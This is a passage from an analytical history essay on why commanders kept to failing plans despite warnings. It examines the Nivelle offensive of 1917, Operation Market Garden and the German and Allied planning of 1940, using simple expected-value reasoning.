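The limit probably also made the offensive easier to approve. In the worked example, the threshold for launching was a 0.56 chance of success. If a reliable stop rule reduces the loss from a failed attack from 150 to 60, launching is worth 100p − 60(1 − p), and the threshold falls to about 0.31. A minister who puts the chance at 0.4 would approve the attack with the rule and refuse it without. If the rule then fails, he has approved an attack he would have refused had he known the rule wouldn't work.

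### From 16 April to 9 May

The infantry made good progress at first, but by early afternoon the advance had slowed and then stopped, and German counterattacks drove the French back in many places. General Blondlat of the 2nd Colonial Corps reported that wind, mist, rain and snow had kept the aircraft from observing for the guns or photographing the damage. His infantry moved more slowly than the timetable assumed, so the creeping barrage, which kept to schedule, was soon too far ahead to protect them.

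By 18 April the 48 hours were up and there was no breakthrough, but Nivelle continued for a few more days. According to Chemins de mémoire, he suspended the attack on 21 April and then resumed it. Castelnau believed the offensive was over when he wrote a long private analysis of it on 23 April, but Nivelle ordered a resumption on 30 April. By then Nivelle had given up on a breakthrough and mainly wanted to take the rest of the ridge and the heights near Reims from which German guns could shell the city.

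The offensive made real gains. Weapons and Warfare's *Nivelle’s failure was no greater than that of others* emphasizes the prisoners, the captured guns and the advance of General Charles Mangin's Sixth Army, which moved forward several kilometers when the Germans gave up a salient near Vailly. The French took about 28,000 prisoners and 187 guns in all, a respectable total for a trench offensive, but the December attack at Verdun had taken more than a third as many prisoners in four days, on a quarter of the front. Cowan, in *Holding Out*, a study of the German army in this battle, judges that the French made only tactical gains, which bore no relation to their casualties or to Nivelle's aims.

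Estimates of those casualties vary widely. Chenu gives 180,000, close to the usual figure of about 187,000. Chemins de mémoire gives 350,000, which is hard to reconcile with the others unless it covers more of the front or a longer period. The historian Robert Doughty puts French losses on the Aisne at 134,000 for 16 to 25 April alone, including 30,000 dead. Most of the losses therefore came early, so stopping on 18 April would have prevented only some of them.

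The government made Pétain chief of the general staff at the end of April and gave him Nivelle's command on 15 May. By then French soldiers had begun to mutiny. By early June the mutinies had affected nearly half of the infantry divisions to some degree. Most mutineers stayed in their trenches and were willing to defend them but refused to attack. Nivelle had raised hopes very high, and the offensive's failure badly damaged morale. The historian Denis Rolland, writing for 1914-1918-online, treats the failure as only one of several causes of the mutinies.

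### Why nobody applied the limit

Nivelle was badly placed to judge his own offensive. He had won his command on the strength of his method and kept it at Compiègne by offering to resign, so stopping after two days would very likely have ended his career. Fear of that is not strictly the sunk-cost error, because the loss was still in the future. But it gave him a personal reason to continue, while his soldiers would suffer the casualties.

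Nivelle's closest aide may have had a personal reason to press on. Edward Spears, a British liaison officer at French headquarters, later wrote that the aide was dying of tuberculosis and wanted to help win the war before the disease killed him. Spears was guessing at the aide's motives, and he admitted that he had not understood this at the time.

The ministers had not settled what would follow if the breakthrough failed. When Nivelle replaced it with smaller objectives, he could say that he was fighting a different battle, to which the limit did not apply. The word "breakthrough" was also vague, since nobody seems to have fixed a line or a town that the troops had to reach by a given hour. This can't explain much of why the offensive continued, because hardly anyone could have believed on 18 April that the army had broken through. But later experiments on minimum targets suggest that a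 definite figure makes a change of course more likely. The starting time was unclear too, because General Anthoine's Fourth Army joined the offensive on 17 April and had been fighting for only a day, with some success, on 18 April.

The ministers could have ordered Nivelle to stop, and Chenu is surprised that a government hostile to the offensive did nothing visible to dissuade him. Castelnau blamed the ministers' procrastination and the lack of a proper system for controlling operations. His note is valuable because he wrote it within a week of the attack, but he had been passed over for Nivelle's job and despised the operations staff. Lyautey had proposed a staff under the war minister to approve or reject headquarters' plans, but Briand put it off, so the ministers relied heavily on Nivelle's headquarters for their picture of the battle. Even a better staff might not have been enough.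 Chenu treats the British system as the model, but Haig continued the Somme offensive under it until November 1916.

Nivelle's subordinates did not stop him either. From August to October 1917, a commission under General Brugère took evidence on the failure. According to Weapons and Warfare, Micheler, Mangin and General Mazel of the Fifth Army admitted to the commission that they had had doubts, but said they had felt bound to obey. The commission's brief covered only 16 to 23 April, which excluded the decision to resume the offensive.

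### The case for continuing

The best reason to continue was to support the British army, which had attacked at Arras on 9 April partly to help the French. Cowan regards its success that day as the high point of the joint offensive. If the French had stopped on 18 April, the Germans could have moved reserves north against Haig, who pressed the French in late April to keep going. On 4 May the British and French governments agreed in Paris to continue with limited attacks, thereby approving the fighting that the 48-hour limit was supposed to prevent.

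Nivelle also had a local argument for continuing the attack. Parts of his army had stopped below the crest, where the Germans could look down on them, and a short advance might have given them a safer line to hold. He could also point to German losses, which reached roughly 160,000 by the end of the offensive.

These reasons concern the future, so a commander with no sunk costs could have accepted them. They justify enough pressure to hold the German reserves in place, and perhaps an attack on a few useful heights. They are a weaker defense of repeated large attacks by exhausted divisions against a fully alert enemy. Pétain took the western end of the ridge at La Malmaison in October 1917, with massed artillery on a short front, and the Germans then abandoned the rest.

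## Operation Market Garden, September 1944

The planners of Operation Market Garden had seven days to prepare, compared with Nivelle's four months. In September 1944 Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, commander of the British and Canadian armies in northwest Europe (21st Army Group), tried to cross the Rhine in the Netherlands. Three airborne divisions would land by parachute and glider to seize a line of bridges, and tanks would drive up the road to join them. The attack began on 17 September and failed at the last bridge, in Arnhem.

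In the best-known account, an intelligence officer showed his general photographs of German tanks near Arnhem, and the general ignored them. The photographs were real, but they were weak evidence. The Allies also had stronger evidence that Arnhem was a bad place to attack, and responded by enlarging the force but keeping the objective.

### One road and a chain of bridges

The operation combined an airborne assault, "Market", with a ground advance, "Garden". The American 101st Airborne Division was to take the bridges between Eindhoven and Veghel, and the American 82nd those at Grave and Nijmegen. The British 1st Airborne Division, with a Polish brigade, was to take the bridge at Arnhem. The British XXX Corps would start near the Belgian border, 64 miles from Arnhem, relieve each division in turn and push on to the IJsselmeer, a large lake north of Arnhem. If the plan worked, the British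 would have gone around the end of Germany's frontier fortifications and could attack the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region.

*Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, describes a single main highway through flat country, where ditches and soft ground would keep vehicles on the road almost the whole way. Lieutenant General Brian Horrocks of XXX Corps said at a briefing that he meant to send 20,000 vehicles up the highway in sixty hours. He expected to reach Arnhem by the end of the fourth day. In private, he asked how many days' rations the airborne troops would carry and how long they could hold out.

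The RAF Museum's *The Royal Air Force and Operation Market Garden* counts five major bridges and concludes that failure at any one point would have ruined the operation. If each bridge had a 90 percent chance of being captured intact, independently of the others, the chance of capturing all five intact would be about 59 percent. That estimate is slightly too low as a chance of success, since engineers could replace a small canal bridge in a night, as they did at Son, but they could not do the same on the big rivers, which were 200 to 400 yards wide.

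There were also only enough transport aircraft to carry about half the troops of the three divisions at once. The division commanders asked for two flights on the first day, but the air commanders said this would leave no time to repair the aircraft or rest the crews. Lieutenant General Lewis Brereton, who commanded the First Allied Airborne Army, agreed with the air commanders. The landings would therefore take several days and need good weather on each.

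### From Comet to Market, 4 to 10 September

Market Garden grew out of a smaller plan called Comet, which Montgomery's headquarters approved on 4 September. Under Comet, the British 1st Airborne Division was to seize the crossings over all three big rivers, the Maas, the Waal and the Lower Rhine. The German army was then in headlong retreat from Normandy, and its defenses in the Netherlands looked thin.

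The next day, British codebreakers deciphered an order sending parts of the 9th and 10th SS Panzer Divisions to rest and refit in an area that included Arnhem. On 6 September another message placed the 9th and the headquarters of its parent formation, II SS Panzer Corps, at Arnhem. Ritchie (2024), in *Arnhem*, a study for the Ministry of Defence, finds that Montgomery's intelligence staff took this calmly. They had reasonable grounds, since the divisions might never have carried out the order in such a chaotic retreat and had lost most of their strength in France. The staff still passed the warning to the airborne troops, in disguised form to protect the codebreaking. On 7 September the 1st Airborne Division estimated in its own summary that the Germans had about 50 tanks north of Arnhem and perhaps a division's worth of troops in the area.

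Lieutenant General Miles Dempsey, whose Second Army would have to reach Arnhem by road, was less calm. He wrote in his diary that the enemy understood the importance of Arnhem and Nijmegen and seemed likely to do everything possible to hold them. He proposed crossing the Rhine farther upstream instead, at Wesel in Germany. MacDonald, in *The Decision To Launch Operation MARKET-GARDEN*, notes that crossing at Wesel would have kept the British next to the American First Army and away from the growing German strength on the Dutch-Belgian border.

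Montgomery refused, and had his own arguments. Wesel lay on the edge of the Ruhr, in one of the densest belts of anti-aircraft guns in Europe, and the air commanders advised against going there. The first V-2 rockets had hit London on 8 September, and the British Chiefs of Staff liked Arnhem because an advance there could cut off the launch areas on the Dutch coast from their main supplies in Germany. Montgomery and Dempsey settled on a bigger airborne force. A war diary published by the Pegasus Archive records that Comet was called off at 4 p.m. on 10 September, "owing to tactical situation". General Dwight Eisenhower, the Supreme Allied Commander, approved Market the same day.

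The change was a real response to contrary evidence. It raised the number of airborne divisions from one to three and left the British 1st Airborne with only Arnhem to take. But the plan still depended on a single road, and half of the enlarged force would arrive on the second day or later, when the Germans would be ready for it. The Germans had also replaced a plan in time before attacking France in 1940, but they moved their main attack to a different place.

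### How the warnings faded

On 11 September Montgomery complained that without more supplies he could not attack before the 23rd, and that the delay would give the Germans time to organize. Eisenhower promised him a thousand tons a day, and Montgomery set the date at 17 September. Meanwhile the Dutch resistance was reporting that soldiers of the 9th SS Panzer Division had moved into a barracks in Arnhem. On 14 September another Dutch report, sent to the British intelligence service MI6, gave the division's locations just northeast of the city.

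The British distrusted such reports. Klinkert (2019), in *Operation Market Garden*, traces this to an earlier disaster in which the Germans had caught many of the British agents dropped into the Netherlands. The fear of infiltration was sound. Christiaan Lindemans, a Dutch resistance man whom the British sent across the lines that very week, was working for German intelligence. (Klinkert thinks his betrayal made little difference, because the Germans already expected an attempt on the Rhine.)

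But distrust of the resistance was a weak reason to dismiss these reports. They agreed with the decrypts, which the resistance had never seen, so each source made the other more credible. Montgomery's headquarters was one of the few places where officers could see both.

On 12 September Lieutenant Colonel Anthony Tasker, the airborne army's intelligence chief, flew to Belgium and found the staffs there far more optimistic than the papers he had been reading. They told him that many of the German units once reported around Arnhem had gone to the front. He found no direct evidence of much more than anti-aircraft guns at Arnhem and Nijmegen. On 13 September a summary within the 1st Airborne Division still mentioned 10,000 troops to the north, possibly "a battle-scarred Pz Div or two reforming". The next day's summary offered "a more optimistic estimate". Its writers reasoned that the Germans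 were desperate for men, so every man who could carry a weapon must already be fighting, and the barracks at Arnhem were unlikely to hold combat troops.

This argument about what the Germans ought to be doing displaced several reports of what they were actually doing. The lack of direct evidence also meant less than it seemed to. Bad weather had stopped photographic flights over the Netherlands on 7, 8, 14 and 15 September, and no new decrypt had mentioned the panzer corps at Arnhem. The optimists were nearly right, though. On 9 September Field Marshal Walther Model, the German commander, had ordered the 10th SS on into Germany and told the 9th to prepare to move toward Aachen. By 17 September, however, only small parts of either division had left.

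Brigadier Gerald Lathbury, whose brigade was to take the Arnhem bridge, told an official historian in 1954 that he had heard about the panzer corps at a briefing for Comet. That warning had helped turn Comet into Market, but he said nobody mentioned the corps in the later briefings for Market. "I certainly never considered it in my plan," he wrote.

Eisenhower's intelligence chief, Major General Kenneth Strong, took the Dutch reports seriously. Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, went to see Montgomery about them shortly before the attack. He wanted a second division at Arnhem, if necessary one of the American divisions due to land farther south. Bedell Smith recalled after the war that Montgomery "ridiculed the idea". Montgomery may have been right to refuse, because moving an American division would have left part of the road uncovered. Like Dempsey's compromise a few days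 earlier, Bedell Smith's proposal was to add troops, and he does not seem to have asked Montgomery to give up Arnhem.

### The photographs

The story of the photographs comes from Major Brian Urquhart, the chief intelligence officer of the British Airborne Corps. (Major General Roy Urquhart, who commanded the 1st Airborne Division, was a different man.) In 1967 he told an interviewer for Cornelius Ryan's book *A Bridge Too Far* that he had received several low-level pictures of tanks near Arnhem and shown them to the corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, who seemed uninterested and wondered whether the tanks even worked. Soon afterward Urquhart lost his post, officially for medical reasons. In his memoirs, twenty years later, he added that he had requested the reconnaissance flight himself to convince Browning.

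Several searches of the British archives failed to find the pictures. Then in 2014 a print turned up in a collection of RAF photographs at Wageningen University in the Netherlands. Flight Lieutenant Brian Fuge had taken it from a Spitfire on 12 September, on a flight that produced 942 frames. Two of them show tanks and other vehicles along a track in the Deelerwoud, a forest a few miles north of Arnhem, with what look like fuel dumps nearby.

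Fuge was flying high with his camera pointing straight down, but Urquhart remembered low-level pictures. Ritchie thinks Urquhart saw enlargements of Fuge's frames and misremembered how the pilot had taken them. For low flights, Fuge's squadron used forward-facing cameras that covered only a small area, so they suited bridges and other fixed targets but not a search for tanks in a forest. The squadron's records contain no low-level search for tanks in a forest. Another officer, Major Anthony Hibbert, remembered Urquhart showing him pictures of Panzer IV tanks under trees on about 12 September, which fits Fuge's flight well.

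Ritchie identifies the tanks as early Panzer IVs with short guns and Panzer IIIs, a type that had left front-line service. A battalion of the 9th SS Panzer Division was based in a nearby village, but no record shows that it had tanks like these. The training regiment of the Hermann Göring Division did have them, and it had used the area for years. On 11 September it received orders to send everything it had left toward Eindhoven. Its commander noted in his diary that even the recruits had to go.

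Fuge flew over the next morning. When a second aircraft photographed the forest late that afternoon, the track was empty and the fuel dumps had shrunk. On 17 September, American paratroopers landing near Son, far to the south, met the same mixture of old tanks. The tanks opened fire from an orchard, Allied aircraft attacked them, and the crews fled.

The identification is only probable, because nobody knows exactly how many tanks the regiment had in September and the modern scans are less sharp than the enlargements interpreters could make in 1944. If Ritchie is right, the tanks in the famous photographs had left Arnhem five days before the British landed.

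Even an officer who knew nothing of their departure had reason to give the photographs little weight. The Allies knew that the Germans trained tank crews north of Arnhem, so a few old tanks were nearly as likely to be there if the city was weakly held as if it was strongly held. In the terms of the earlier worked example, such a report should barely change the estimated chance of success. The 1st Airborne Division already expected some armor and was bringing anti-tank guns. The New York Review of Books, in a review of Antony Beevor's history of the battle, instead calls the photographs redundant because the decrypts had already revealed the panzer divisions.

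The legend is also misleading about what beat the British. According to the Ministry of Defence's commemorative booklet *Operation Market Garden*, the two SS divisions had at most 3,000 men each and about 12 working tanks between them. Most of the tanks the airborne troops faced came from Germany or other fronts after the landings. But the divisions had experienced officers, armored cars, plenty of ammunition and training in fighting airborne landings. Other units could form around them quickly.

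### Stronger warnings

Arnhem was a garrison town with five barracks that could hold about 5,000 men, and Ede, near the landing zones, had room for another 3,000. The Allies had captured orders for German home-defense troops to strengthen the Rhine crossings. Ritchie argues that even without the Dutch reports, the barracks and the bridge were enough to indicate that a large German presence was very likely. Montgomery's staff maintained that the barracks were empty.

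More Germans were arriving from the coast. When the British took Antwerp on 4 September, they trapped the German Fifteenth Army against the sea, with only the Scheldt estuary as a way out. A day later, aerial photographs showed barges and 150 to 200 vehicles gathering by the quays. The Germans ferried six divisions, some 100,000 men, across the estuary over 16 days, and at least three of those divisions helped defeat Market Garden. British intelligence officers followed the evacuation and realized that some of these troops might join the battle, but Ritchie finds that this had no effect on the plans.

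The terrain was the least ambiguous warning, since it would not change before the attack. An intelligence summary of 7 September described drainage ditches up to 12 feet wide. *The Battle of Arnhem* (Leslie C., 2019), a CIA officer's review of Beevor's book, recounts that the Dutch staff college had set an examination question on the route from Nijmegen to Arnhem and failed any candidate who advanced straight up the main road. Prince Bernhard, the Dutch commander-in-chief, warned Montgomery that tanks could not leave the road, but Montgomery would not listen, and the planners did not consult the prince's staff.

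The planners did use some of this evidence. They chose landing zones six to eight miles to the west because gliders could not land safely among the ditches south of the Arnhem bridge and the number of anti-aircraft guns around the city was rising fast. This made the landing safer but gave the Germans several hours to react before the British could reach the bridge in strength. Again the evidence changed how the Allies would attack Arnhem, but nobody with the power to decide asked whether Arnhem was still worth attacking if the landing had to be so far away.

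Ritchie thinks the speed of the German reaction probably did more than anything else to decide the battle. Nobody could have learned from a photograph or a decrypt how fast the Germans would react, but commanders who had fought them for years had reason to expect a quick response.

### Objections among the airborne commanders

Major General Stanisław Sosabowski, who commanded the Polish brigade, said openly from the start that the operation would fail. At a briefing he interrupted the divisional commander's account of the plan with "But the Germans, General…the Germans!" He distrusted any plan that assumed the enemy would do so little, and he needed no secret information to object. Major General Richard Gale, who had led the British 6th Airborne Division in Normandy, told Browning that he would have resigned rather than carry out the plan. Browning asked him to keep this to himself to protect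 morale.

Browning has a bad reputation, and Beevor's account makes it worse. He had seen no action since the First World War, and after a string of cancelled operations he badly wanted to lead his corps in battle before Germany collapsed. Klinkert adds that he was reluctant to pass on information that might spread pessimism. But Browning told the 1st Airborne's senior officers about the panzer corps on 7 September, during the planning for Comet, so he did not simply suppress the intelligence. The RAF Museum repeats his most famous objection, that Arnhem might be "a bridge too far", but Beevor doubts that he ever said it.

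After the battle Browning had Sosabowski dismissed, and Montgomery wrote to London that the Polish brigade had fought very badly. Browning received a knighthood. These outcomes, like the Fourth Army's threat to critics in 1916, gave officers little reason to speak up the next time.

### The battle

The landings on 17 September went extremely well, but Lieutenant Colonel John Frost's battalion reached the Arnhem bridge more than six hours after the first parachute drops. An SS training battalion of 435 men, which happened to be in the woods beside the landing zones, blocked one of the routes into the city, and other hastily assembled units held up the rest of the division. About 750 men reached the north end of the bridge but never took the south end.

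The Germans blew up the bridge at Son, which delayed XXX Corps overnight on 18 September, and they held the bridge at Nijmegen until 20 September. Horrocks had hoped to be in Arnhem that evening, but his leading tanks were still eight miles away. German troops overran the last defenders of the Arnhem bridge the next morning. The rest of the division held a shrinking pocket by the river until the night of 25 September, when about 2,500 men got back across.

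About 1,500 British airborne troops were killed and 6,000 captured. XXX Corps had another 1,500 casualties and the Americans nearly 4,000. The western Netherlands stayed under German occupation, and at least 18,000 Dutch people died in the famine that winter.

### Why Arnhem remained the objective

In late August Eisenhower's intelligence staff had written that the enemy in the west "has had it". On 6 September the director of operations at the War Office in London calculated that the army could be in Berlin by the 28th. People who believed this took reports that German units were "refitting" to mean that those units were finished. Brigadier Edgar Williams, Montgomery's intelligence chief, still insisted on 18 September that the 9th SS could not be in a very formidable state. Klinkert lists Williams among those who had tried to warn Montgomery, which is hard to reconcile with the documents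 Ritchie quotes. Montgomery admitted in his memoirs that he had known about the panzer corps and had wrongly supposed that it could not fight effectively.

The optimism had been reasonable in August, but it continued after the evidence had stopped supporting it. By the second week of September the Germans had formed a line along the Belgian canals and were fighting hard. The intelligence officer of the 82nd Airborne thought it "little short of remarkable" that they had regained such control over their scattered troops.

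Montgomery also wanted the main Allied thrust to go through his sector, under his command, and a bridgehead over the Rhine would have made that hard for Eisenhower to refuse. Eisenhower supported the operation himself. *Intelligence Planning for Airborne Operations* (Piper, 1997) quotes him as having "insisted upon" it. When Bedell Smith raised the alarm, Eisenhower let him take his concerns to Montgomery and left the decision there, so, as with Nivelle, it fell to the man who had the most to lose from changing the plan.

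The Allies also had an airborne army waiting in England. Its planners had considered eighteen operations since the summer, and three had come close to launching. Generals in Washington wanted to see what the army could do, and MacDonald compares the troops to coins burning a hole in the pocket of Eisenhower's headquarters. Part of the motive may have been sunk cost, if commanders felt that the training would be wasted unless the troops fought. But a general who had received a fresh, well-trained reserve for nothing would also have looked for a way to use it. The better question is whether Arnhem was the best use. Keeping transport aircraft ready for airborne operations also reduced supply deliveries. General Omar Bradley complained that one cancelled drop, at Tournai, had deprived his armies of an average of 823 tons of supplies a day for six days.

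The cancelled operations are also evidence that these commanders could abandon a plan, since they had repeatedly dropped plans within days of making them. In most cases, though, they cancelled because the ground troops were about to reach the objective first, and it is easy to cancel a plan because of success. Comet is the one clear case in which stiffer German resistance caused a cancellation, and its replacement had the same objective.

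Market Garden is weak evidence at best that heavy planning makes people rigid. The operation order was days old when the aircraft took off, and even Comet had been approved less than two weeks before. The planners had hardly had time to grow attached to the details, and if anything had too little time. When further work showed that the landings would take four days instead of three, Brereton kept to one flight a day. Commanders held to the choice of Arnhem despite the evidence, but Montgomery had made that choice before anyone worked out the details. A looser plan to take Arnhem would have met the same German forces.

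### The case for the decision

HistoryNet holds that the decrypts and the Dutch reports together should have shown Allied commanders that the operation was unlikely to succeed. That judgment relies partly on hindsight. The reports showed that two weakened divisions were near Arnhem, which made the plan riskier but not hopeless.

The blogger secretaryrofdefenserock argues in *In Defense of Operation Market Garden* that commanders who stop whenever a depleted enemy unit appears will never keep up momentum. He also points out that the Allies took six of their seven main objectives. The first argument is good, but the second is much weaker because the plan depended on taking every bridge. Without Arnhem, the Allies had a long, narrow strip of Dutch territory that led nowhere and that two American divisions had to help defend through a wet autumn.

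The best defense of the decision to launch is that an early Rhine crossing might have shortened the war by months. If success in the worked example is worth 300 instead of 100, the chance of success needed to justify launching falls from 0.56 to 0.31, and many well-informed officers would have put the chance above 0.31 on 16 September. MacDonald argues similarly that the Germans were disorganized, the opportunity would not last, and a risk that would have been foolish in July could be sensible in September.

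The first weakness in this defense is that the Allies might not have been able to exploit a success. Their supplies still came mostly from the Normandy beaches, and three newly arrived American divisions had to stay behind there so that their trucks could carry 500 tons a day to the British.

The alternative to Market Garden was also worth more than the small loss that the worked example assigns to cancelling. Montgomery could have used the same troops to clear the Scheldt and open the port of Antwerp, as Admiral Bertram Ramsay was urging. If that was worth 50 on the same scale, the threshold rises from 0.31 to 0.44. Eisenhower knew he was delaying the opening of Antwerp and thought a short delay was acceptable. The first Allied ship unloaded there on 28 November, 85 days after the British had captured the docks intact.

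## May 1940: Germany changed its plan and the Allies kept theirs

Germany spent seven months preparing to attack France and the Low Countries, and moved the main attack to a different part of the front less than three months before it began. The French and British spent the same months preparing to advance into Belgium, and kept to that idea. Germany attacked on 10 May 1940. Its troops crossed the river Meuse at Sedan on 13 May and reached the Channel a week later, cutting off the best French and British divisions in Belgium. France signed an armistice on 22 June.

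Both sides had planned in great detail, and both had to decide what to make of the same set of captured papers.

### A plan with few defenders

Hitler ordered the offensive on 9 October 1939. The army high command produced a plan on 19 October and a revised version ten days later. In both, Army Group B would make the main attack in the north, through Belgium toward the Channel coast, much as the Germans had done in 1914. The aim was to defeat part of the Allied armies and win bases for the air and sea war against Britain.

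Army Group A, farther south, had a supporting role. Its chief of staff, Erich von Manstein, thought the plan could bring only a partial victory. He wanted to send the main force through the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills in southern Belgium and Luxembourg, cross the Meuse near Sedan and drive to the mouth of the Somme. By then the Allied armies would have advanced into Belgium, and the Germans would be behind them. Melvin's *Manstein and Sichelschnitt* counts six memoranda that Manstein sent up the chain of command, starting on 31 October.

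The proposal had a serious flaw. The tank commander Heinz Guderian had told Manstein that it would work only with enough armored (panzer) divisions, if possible all of them, but Manstein's memorandum of 6 December left eight of the army's ten with Army Group B. Melvin speculates that Manstein may have thought it too early to ask for more.

Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, and Walther von Brauchitsch, its commander-in-chief, turned Manstein down. But they did not much like their own plan, because they did not want to attack in the west at all. Geoffrey Wawro's *Success of the German Army* mentions a theory that the army gave Hitler a poor plan to discourage him from widening the war. Hitler disliked the plan too. In November he gave Army Group A a tank corps under Guderian and told it to seize a crossing near Sedan, though the main attack stayed in the north.

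Bad weather and these disagreements led to 29 changes and postponements before the Germans attacked. Each delay gave the critics more time. Unlike Haig in 1916, who had a promise to France to keep, Hitler had no ally waiting for him to attack on a given day.

### The papers at Mechelen

On 10 January 1940 Hitler set the attack for 17 January. The same day Major Helmuth Reinberger, a staff officer in an airborne division, was flying to a meeting in Cologne. He had accepted a lift from another major, Erich Hoenmanns, who needed the flying hours and wanted to take his laundry to his wife. Hoenmanns got lost in fog, his engine stopped, and he crash-landed near Mechelen-aan-de-Maas, just inside Belgium.

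Reinberger was breaking regulations by carrying part of the plan for the attack. He tried twice to burn the papers, the second time in the stove of the border guardhouse, where a Belgian captain pulled them out. The surviving pages mostly concerned Reinberger's own division, but they outlined an attack on Belgium and the Netherlands.

The next day the Belgians gave a two-page summary to General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied supreme commander, without telling him where it came from. They also led Reinberger to believe they could not make sense of the fragments, and then let him meet the German attachés. He told the attachés that he had burned the papers. On 13 January Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' chief of operations, wrote in his diary that the papers had certainly been burned.

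Gamelin saw a chance to get his troops into Belgium before the Germans arrived. On 14 January he ordered them to the frontier, over the protests of his deputy, General Alphonse Georges. But the Belgians wanted to stay neutral and did not invite him in. Hitler called off the attack on 16 January, mainly because of snow.

Gamelin had believed since September that the main German attack would come across the Belgian plain. The captured papers seemed to confirm this, and at the time he was right. But they were much weaker evidence about an attack four months later, because an enemy who suspects the other side has his plan may change it.

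Historians disagree about how much the crash influenced the Germans. In the traditional account, Hitler demanded a new plan because of it, and Jodl's diary for 16 January does record Hitler asking for a new basis that would secure secrecy and surprise. The German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser thinks Hitler only wanted a shorter approach march, so that the Allies would have less warning. A revised order of 30 January still put the main attack in the north, which supports Frieser. He thinks the crash helped the Germans more by setting off the alert, which let them see where the Allies would go if they expected an invasion.

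By 13 February, Hitler was using the captured papers to argue for the change. He told Jodl that the Germans should attack toward Sedan because the papers had convinced the enemy that Germany wanted only the Dutch and Belgian coasts. The same papers had given Gamelin more reason to go into Belgium.

### The war games

German staffs routinely tested plans in war games, in which officers play the two sides on a map and a director decides what happens. Between Christmas and the New Year, the general staff played an attack through the Ardennes at its headquarters near Berlin. Colonel Ulrich Liss, who ran intelligence on the western armies, commanded the Allied side and had to decide as a French general would. The attack worked very well. In another exercise, officers used maps and aerial photographs to calculate where each column would be on the Ardennes roads at any time.

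Halder was not yet persuaded. He also wanted to be rid of Manstein, who learned on 27 January that he would command an infantry corps in Stettin, far from the western front. Before leaving, Manstein ran one more war game at Koblenz on 7 February. It showed that Guderian's corps would be in trouble if it attacked across the Meuse alone. Halder watched and wrote in his diary that there was "no sense" in such an attack. After a second game on 14 February, he wrote, "The whole tank operation is planned wrong!"

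These games exposed a fault in the compromise Halder was defending, which sent one tank corps to Sedan and kept most of the armor elsewhere. He may also have found Manstein's idea easier to accept once Manstein had left. After the war Halder claimed the plan had been his own.

Meanwhile one of Manstein's staff officers had described the idea to an old friend, Hitler's adjutant Rudolf Schmundt. Schmundt told Hitler, who wanted to hear more. To avoid alerting the high command, Schmundt invited Manstein to a breakfast in Berlin on 17 February with several other newly appointed commanders. Hitler kept Manstein for an hour afterward and agreed with him. On 24 February the high command issued a new plan, which gave Army Group A the main attack and seven of the ten panzer divisions.

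The Germans then had 76 days to work out the details. On 24 April one panzer corps commander found in a war game that the plan for moving two corps through the Ardennes was dangerously complicated. Guderian rehearsed the crossing at Sedan with the air general who would support him. The day before the real crossing, Guderian's superior arranged a different kind of air attack, but the new order reached the squadrons too late and the airmen did what they had rehearsed. Guderian reused his written order from a war game, changing only the date and time, so in this case detailed preparation saved him time he badly needed.

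A war game is only as reliable as its assumptions. Before 1914, the younger Moltke found in a game that two of his armies would run out of ammunition two days too early, so he formed motorized ammunition units. But the games left out diplomacy, and Britain's entry into the war took the Germans by surprise. In February 1941, officers gaming the invasion of the Soviet Union predicted that Germany would destroy about 240 Soviet divisions, leaving 60. The Germans destroyed 248 and then faced another 220. Commanders can also ignore a game's results, as the Germans did in 1918 when games showed that their spring offensive had little chance of decisive success.

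### Gamelin's three versions

Gamelin also revised his plan during the winter. He drew up three versions, each sending French and British troops farther into the Low Countries than the one before (Shuster 2023, *Trying Not to Lose It*).

| Version | Date | Allied line in the north | French Seventh Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escaut plan | September 1939 | The river Escaut, joining the Belgians at Ghent | Mostly in reserve near Reims |
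| Dyle plan | November 1939 | The river Dyle, 65 to 95 km farther east | At the northern end of the line |
| Breda variant | 12 March 1940 | As in the Dyle plan, but extended into the Netherlands | About 48 km farther on, toward Breda |

Gamelin had good reasons for going into Belgium. France's main industrial region lay near the Belgian border, and the British feared German air and submarine bases on the coast. He thought he had too few divisions to hold the Germans, and joining with the Belgians and Dutch would add 32. When the battle began, 151 Allied divisions faced 135 German ones. He also worried that if the Low Countries fell, the British might withdraw from the continent.

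The extension to Breda is much harder to defend. It was an attempt to keep contact with ten Dutch divisions, and it left a mobile army about 240 kilometers from Sedan, where the French needed a reserve. Suppose that sending the Seventh Army to Breda gains 10 if the main German attack comes through Belgium, and loses 100 if it comes through the center. If q is the chance of an attack through the center, the move is worth on average

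10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

and it makes sense only if q is below about 0.09. A general who was 90 percent sure that the attack would come through Belgium should have kept the reserve. The figures are invented, but the lesson holds whenever the possible loss is much larger than the gain. Gamelin could have insured against an Ardennes attack without thinking it likely.

### Warnings about the Ardennes

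In 1938 General André-Gaston Prételat, who was due to command the French Second Army in wartime, held exercises on a German attack through the Ardennes. He concluded that the French could not hold the region. Critics accused him of pessimism, but his estimate of how long the Germans would need to break through proved only three hours off. His exercises were good evidence that the Germans could attack there quickly, though not that they would.

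Georges objected to the Breda extension because it took away his reserves, and he warned that the main German attack might come in the center. Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question.

On 13 March, the day after Gamelin ordered the extension, French intelligence received a report of a large amount of bridging equipment. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* lists this among several signs of a possible Ardennes offensive, and argues that the French fitted such signs to what they already believed. Bridging equipment alone was a weak sign, since the Germans would also have needed it to cross rivers in an attack farther north.

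On 21 March Pierre Taittinger, a member of parliament who had toured the Ardennes front, sent a report to Gamelin and Édouard Daladier, the war minister. He called the defenses around Sedan "rudimentary, not to say embryonic" and thought the army relied too much on the woods and the river. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* calls him the only Frenchman who guessed where the main attack would come, but this overlooks Georges.

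The American historian Ernest May, whom Shuster cites, argues that French intelligence had found many clues to the Ardennes attack but that nobody had put them together. Shuster adds that Allied intelligence focused on counting German divisions and paid little attention to what the Germans might do with them. Each clue was easy to dismiss by itself, like the two weak reports in the earlier worked example.

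The evidence became much stronger once the attack began. Within hours, Allied reports described armored columns moving through the Ardennes, and over the next few days pilots saw long lines of vehicles there. On 10 and 11 May, French cavalry in the Ardennes met a far larger force than they had expected and had to fall back. The leading German troops reached the Meuse on the afternoon of 12 May. Local French commanders assumed that these troops were far ahead of the main body and would wait for it before crossing.

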